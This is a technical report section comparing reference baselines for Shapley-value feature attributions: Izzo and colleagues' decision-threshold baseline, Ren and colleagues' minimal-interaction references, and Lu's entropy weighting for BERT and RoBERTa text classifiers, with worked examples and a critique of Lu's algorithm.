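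### A reference input on the decision threshold

In *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs*, Izzo and colleagues choose a reference input based on how people use the model. If a bank rejects everyone whose predicted probability of default is above 0.5, an output of exactly 0.5 favours neither decision. They call this output the neutrality value and look for an input that produces it.

Many inputs usually do. To choose among them, Izzo and colleagues require every feature to be equally far along its own range, in the direction that raises the output. For a network with a single layer, the search works as follows:

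- Set each feature with a positive weight to its lowest value in the data and each feature with a negative weight to its highest. This gives the lowest output.
- Move all the features together in small steps. When those with positive weights are at their 10th percentile, for example, those with negative weights are at their 90th.
- Stop when the output is close enough to the threshold.

If the features and the network's response are continuous, the output takes every value between its lowest and highest, so the search cannot miss a threshold in that range.

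The choice of threshold can change the ranking. Suppose the features in 10x₁ + x₂ are normally distributed, with a mean of 5 for x₁, a mean of 1 for x₂, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. With a threshold of 40, the search stops when each feature is one standard deviation below its mean.

| Threshold | Reference input | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | (4, 0) | 11 | 4 |
| 51 | (5, 1) | 1 | 3 |
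| 62 | (6, 2) | −9 | 2 |

Each row correctly divides the difference between the output of 55 and the threshold. This suits an applicant who asks why their output fell on the rejection side of the threshold. But a threshold at the average output gives the same scores as the mean reference and again ranks the stronger feature second. A neutral reference input therefore doesn't guarantee that the feature with the larger coefficient ranks first.

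*FairFS* (2026), a method for selecting features in recommender systems, also puts its reference on the decision boundary, but as close as possible to the case being explained. Applied to whole inputs of this linear model, with straight-line distance, that rule would give scores proportional to the squares of the coefficients. For a threshold of 40, x₁ would score about 14.9 and x₂ about 0.1. So two references can both be neutral, in that they lie on the threshold, and still give very different scores.

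Networks with hidden layers need a longer search. Izzo and colleagues treat each node as a small single-layer network. They start at the output and find values for the last hidden layer that make the output equal the threshold. Each value then becomes the target for the node that computes it, and they repeat the search backwards until they reach the inputs. This produces one reference input for each route from a first-layer node to the output, so a network with two hidden layers of ten nodes needs 100 reference inputs, and a network with three such layers needs 1,000. Different parts of the network then receive different values for the same missing feature, so the filled-in case may not correspond to any single applicant.

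Izzo and colleagues tested the method on 100 synthetic datasets and on records of credit card defaults, with a threshold of 0.5. As they removed features, only their neutral baseline brought the absolute log-odds steadily down to zero. It must end at zero by design, because a probability of 0.5 has log-odds of zero. In a second test, they replaced the top-ranked features with their averages, retrained the model and measured how much its performance fell. The random baseline did best on the synthetic data and the neutral baseline did best on the credit data, and they conclude that the two rank features equally well. The main advantage of the neutral baseline is that its scores are easier to interpret, since they are relative to a threshold that matters to the user.

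### Reference values that leave the fewest interactions

Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, look at interactions instead. They divide the output into patterns, each of which is the effect of a particular set of features being present together. For two features, the strength of the joint pattern is:

v(both) − v(first) − v(second) + v(nothing)

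In the model 2a + b + 3ab, with zero as the reference, the Shapley value splits the interaction term, 3ab, equally between a and b.

A different reference can break one pattern into several. Ren and colleagues give the example of the function w(x₁ − 2)(x₂ − 3) at the input (3, 4), where the output is w:

| Reference | Nothing known | x₁ known | x₂ known | Both known | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
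| (2, 3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | w | w/2 | w/2 |
| (1, 1) | 2w | −2w | −w | w | −w | 0 |

The first reference gives only one pattern, the pair, with strength w. The second gives four: a constant of 2w, −4w for x₁, −3w for x₂ and 6w for the pair. In general, m wrong reference values can turn one pattern into as many as 2ᵐ. Ren and colleagues appeal to Occam's razor and define the best reference as the one that leaves the fewest strong patterns.

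They call the scores of −w and 0 incorrect, but these scores do explain why the output is w rather than 2w, the model's output at (1, 1). The stronger argument for (2, 3) is that setting either feature to its reference value makes the whole product zero, which is closer to what people mean by a missing feature.

Counting every pattern would take too long, so Ren and colleagues use a shortcut. Wrong references tend to create patterns with few features, and these affect a feature's marginal contributions even when little else is known. The procedure is:

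- Start with zeros or means as the reference values.
- Estimate each feature's marginal contributions to small known sets, over many inputs.
- Adjust the reference values by gradient descent to reduce the total absolute size of these contributions.
- Repeat until the values settle, then use them as a fixed reference baseline for the Shapley values.

On 100 synthetic functions whose features were 0 or 1, about 98% of the reference values this procedure found were less than 0.5 from those Ren and colleagues considered correct. They also masked parts of 20 photographs and measured the total strength of the patterns that remained or newly appeared, relative to the original image and after subtracting the level found in random noise. The ratio was 0.12 for their references, 0.40 for a conditional baseline, 0.66 for zero and 0.80 for the mean. These results show that the procedure achieves its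 aim, but they don't justify the aim itself. Nor does a test in which their Shapley values were 100% accurate and those from Frye and colleagues' conditional baseline 66%, because Ren and colleagues derived the correct scores from their own principle of the simplest patterns.

The principle is also much less helpful for features that don't interact. One of their test functions includes the term 1.15(x₅ − 0.91). They take 0.91 as the true reference, so x₅ scores only 0.10 when its value is 1. The term can also be written as 1.15x₅ plus a constant of about −1.05, which makes zero the natural reference and raises the score to 1.15. Both forms give the same outputs, so the model's behaviour provides no reason to prefer one reference over the other.

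For 10x₁ + x₂, the procedure chooses the reference values r₁ and r₂ to shrink the contributions 10(x₁ − r₁) and x₂ − r₂. Their total absolute size over many inputs is smallest when r₁ and r₂ are the medians of x₁ and x₂. If the distributions are symmetric, the medians are 5 and 1, which again gives scores of 1 and 3. The method can remove interactions that a poor reference creates, but it still gives a strong feature a low score when that feature's value is ordinary.

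### From an uninformative word to an entropy weight

Lu wants to correct cases such as "plot is fun but confusing", where a replacement for "plot" pushed the output more than "plot" did. The proposed condition compares two probabilities of the label y:

p(y | replacement) = p(y)

The left side is the label's probability given the replacement alone, and the right side is the label's overall rate. If 60% of reviews are negative, a suitable replacement on its own should leave the probability of a negative label at 60%.

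Lu reaches this condition by trying to minimize a replacement's total influence, which is the information it carries alone plus its interactions with the other words. The total can't exceed the sum of the absolute sizes of its parts, so it is zero when every part is zero. Every part is zero if the replacement carries no information about the label in any combination with other words, and such a replacement also satisfies the condition above.

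The reverse doesn't follow, as Lu acknowledges. Suppose a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two binary features is 1, and all four inputs are equally common. An output of 1 has probability one half, whether or not one of the features is known. Any replacement for that feature therefore meets the condition, but it determines the output once the other feature is known. Similarly, a word such as "not" may be weak evidence of a review's sentiment on its own but reverse the meaning of the words around it. This gap is serious because the argument is that interactions cause misranking.

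Lu then makes two approximations. The first avoids estimating p(y) by looking for replacements that leave the model as uncertain as possible among all the labels. The measure of uncertainty is the entropy of the prediction from the replacement alone, divided by its maximum:

weight = − [ sum over labels of p(label | replacement) × log₂ p(label | replacement) ] / log₂(number of labels)

The weight is 1 if all labels are equally likely and 0 if the model is certain of one. It matches the original condition only when the labels are equally common. If 90% of texts have one label, a replacement that leaves that label's probability at 0.9 meets the condition but gets a weight of only 0.47, while a replacement that lowers the probability to 0.5 gets the full weight.

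Related methods use entropy to define a reference without information. *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (2022) uses a trained model to optimize a reference input, and *FRInGe* (2026) defines the reference point among the model's predictions instead of its inputs. Lu's second approximation avoids searching for a reference. It keeps the usual replacements but multiplies the output of each filled-in text by the replacement's weight. With the random baseline, Lu's Algorithm 1 follows Štrumbelj and Kononenko's sampling procedure, except that it weights one of the two outputs. In each sample, the first input keeps word i, and the second takes a replacement for it from a random text. The algorithm computes the weight from that replacement alone, multiplies the second output by it, and subtracts the result from the first output.

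Algorithm 2 does the same for the conditional baseline, with a language model supplying the missing words.

### Results on five text datasets

Lu tested the weighting on film reviews (SST-2), business reviews (Yelp-2), pairs of sentences (SNLI), requests to a voice assistant (SNIPS) and newsgroup posts (20Newsgroup). The classifiers were versions of two related language models, BERT and RoBERTa. Lu explained the classifiers' outputs for 200 to 1,000 texts per dataset and used 1,000 samples to compute the value function.

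In Lu's faithfulness tests with BERT, the weighting improved both baselines on all five datasets, and the weighted random baseline did best overall. Lu also ran a smaller check with 100 samples and five repetitions. The table gives the comprehensiveness scores from that check when padding replaces the top 20% of words. Higher scores are better.

| Baseline | SST-2 | SNIPS | 20Newsgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
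| Random | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Random, weighted | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.70 |
| Conditional | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| Conditional, weighted | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.60 |

These gains are large compared with the variation between runs, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain them. Lu reports that the weighting can also help with RoBERTa, where the two weighted baselines performed about equally well on SST-2 and SNIPS.

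Because the tests replace words with padding or delete them, they may favour a method that gives more weight to replacements resembling a blank. They also select only the highest-ranked words, so they can show whether words that support the label rank near the top, but they give little information about the order of the words that count against it.

Lu also compared the scores with rankings by one language-processing researcher using 74 to 86 texts per model and dataset. The table shows the average rank correlations.

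| Model and dataset | Random | Random, weighted | Conditional | Conditional, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST-2 | 0.097 | 0.229 | 0.115 | 0.182 |
| BERT, SNIPS | 0.129 | 0.132 | 0.165 | 0.095 |
| RoBERTa, SST-2 | 0.095 | 0.113 | 0.173 | 0.137 |
| RoBERTa, SNIPS | 0.129 | 0.121 | −0.001 | 0.038 |

The weighting clearly improved agreement for BERT on film reviews (SST-2). Elsewhere the changes were small or negative, and all the correlations were weak. The researcher agreed much more closely (0.71 to 0.86) with GPT-4, which Lu had also asked to rank the words. But neither set of rankings beat the Shapley-based ones on the faithfulness tests, so the researcher and GPT-4 may have agreed about what the words mean without knowing how the classifier used them. Agreement with people is therefore only weak evidence for or against the weighting, and that includes the improvement on film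 reviews.

### What the printed algorithm computes

The following analysis of Algorithm 1 is this report's own and does not come from Lu. Each sample adds

first output − weight × second output

to the running total. This can be rewritten as the ordinary difference plus an extra term:

(first output − second output) + (1 − weight) × second output

The outputs are probabilities and the weight is at most 1, so the extra term is never negative. The weighting can therefore raise a score but never lower it.

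That helps a positive feature whose score is too low. When "practice" replaces "plot" in Lu's review, the ordinary difference is 0.0347 − 0.5147 = −0.48. Giving "practice" a weight of 0.5 would raise the score to 0.0347 − 0.2574, or about −0.22. The score would be positive only if the weight were below 0.07.

A strongly negative feature can have the opposite problem. Suppose the output is 0.10 with the feature and 0.05 with an even more negative replacement. The ordinary difference is +0.05, which is already too high for a feature that usually lowers the output. Weighting the replacement's output by 0.4 raises the difference to 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.08, which is even less accurate. Lu describes both kinds of error, but the algorithm adjusts scores in a direction that corrects only the first.

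The ranking may be distorted less than the scores. In this example the extra term is only 0.03, compared with 0.26 for "plot", because it is proportional to the output after replacement. A negative feature could fall in the ranking if the other scores rise more. If the features do not interact and every replacement has the same weight, the order does not change, because every score is multiplied by the same positive number and increased by the same amount. The improvements in Lu's experiments must therefore come from differences between the weights or from interactions, and the experiments do not separate the two.

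Unused features can also get positive scores. If a classifier ignores a word completely, the first and second outputs are equal, and the classifier makes the same prediction from any replacement word alone as from an empty text. Suppose it gives an empty text a 0.9 probability of one of two labels, so the weight is 0.47. If the outputs average 0.8, the unused word scores (1 − 0.47) × 0.8, or about 0.42, although the dummy axiom requires a score of zero.

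The scores also don't have to add up to the difference between the actual output and the expected output when no features are known. In an ordinary Shapley calculation, the expected output after one feature joins is also the starting point for the next, so the intermediate values cancel. Here the weight applies only to the starting point, so the intermediate values don't cancel. If the extra term averages 0.25 for each word in a five-word review, the sum of the scores is 1.25 too high.

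Much of the trouble is that Algorithm 1 divides by the number of samples, whereas a weighted average normally divides by the total weight. Suppose a negative word gives an output of 0.10 in two samples. One replacement gives 0.05 with a weight of 0.4, and the other gives 0.60 with a weight of 1.

| Calculation | Average output after replacement | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Without weights | 0.325 | −0.225 |
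| Algorithm 1 as printed | 0.31 | −0.21 |
| Divided by the total weight | 0.443 | −0.343 |

Dividing by the total weight lowers this negative word's score, as Lu intended, because the uninformative replacement now counts for more. It also returns the unused word's score to zero, since all of its replacements have the same weight. The scores still would not add up, because the weights would apply to only one side of each difference. Lu's equation for the weighted output also omits the division, though the code behind the experiments may include it. Running both versions on the same texts would show how much of the reported improvement depends on the omission.
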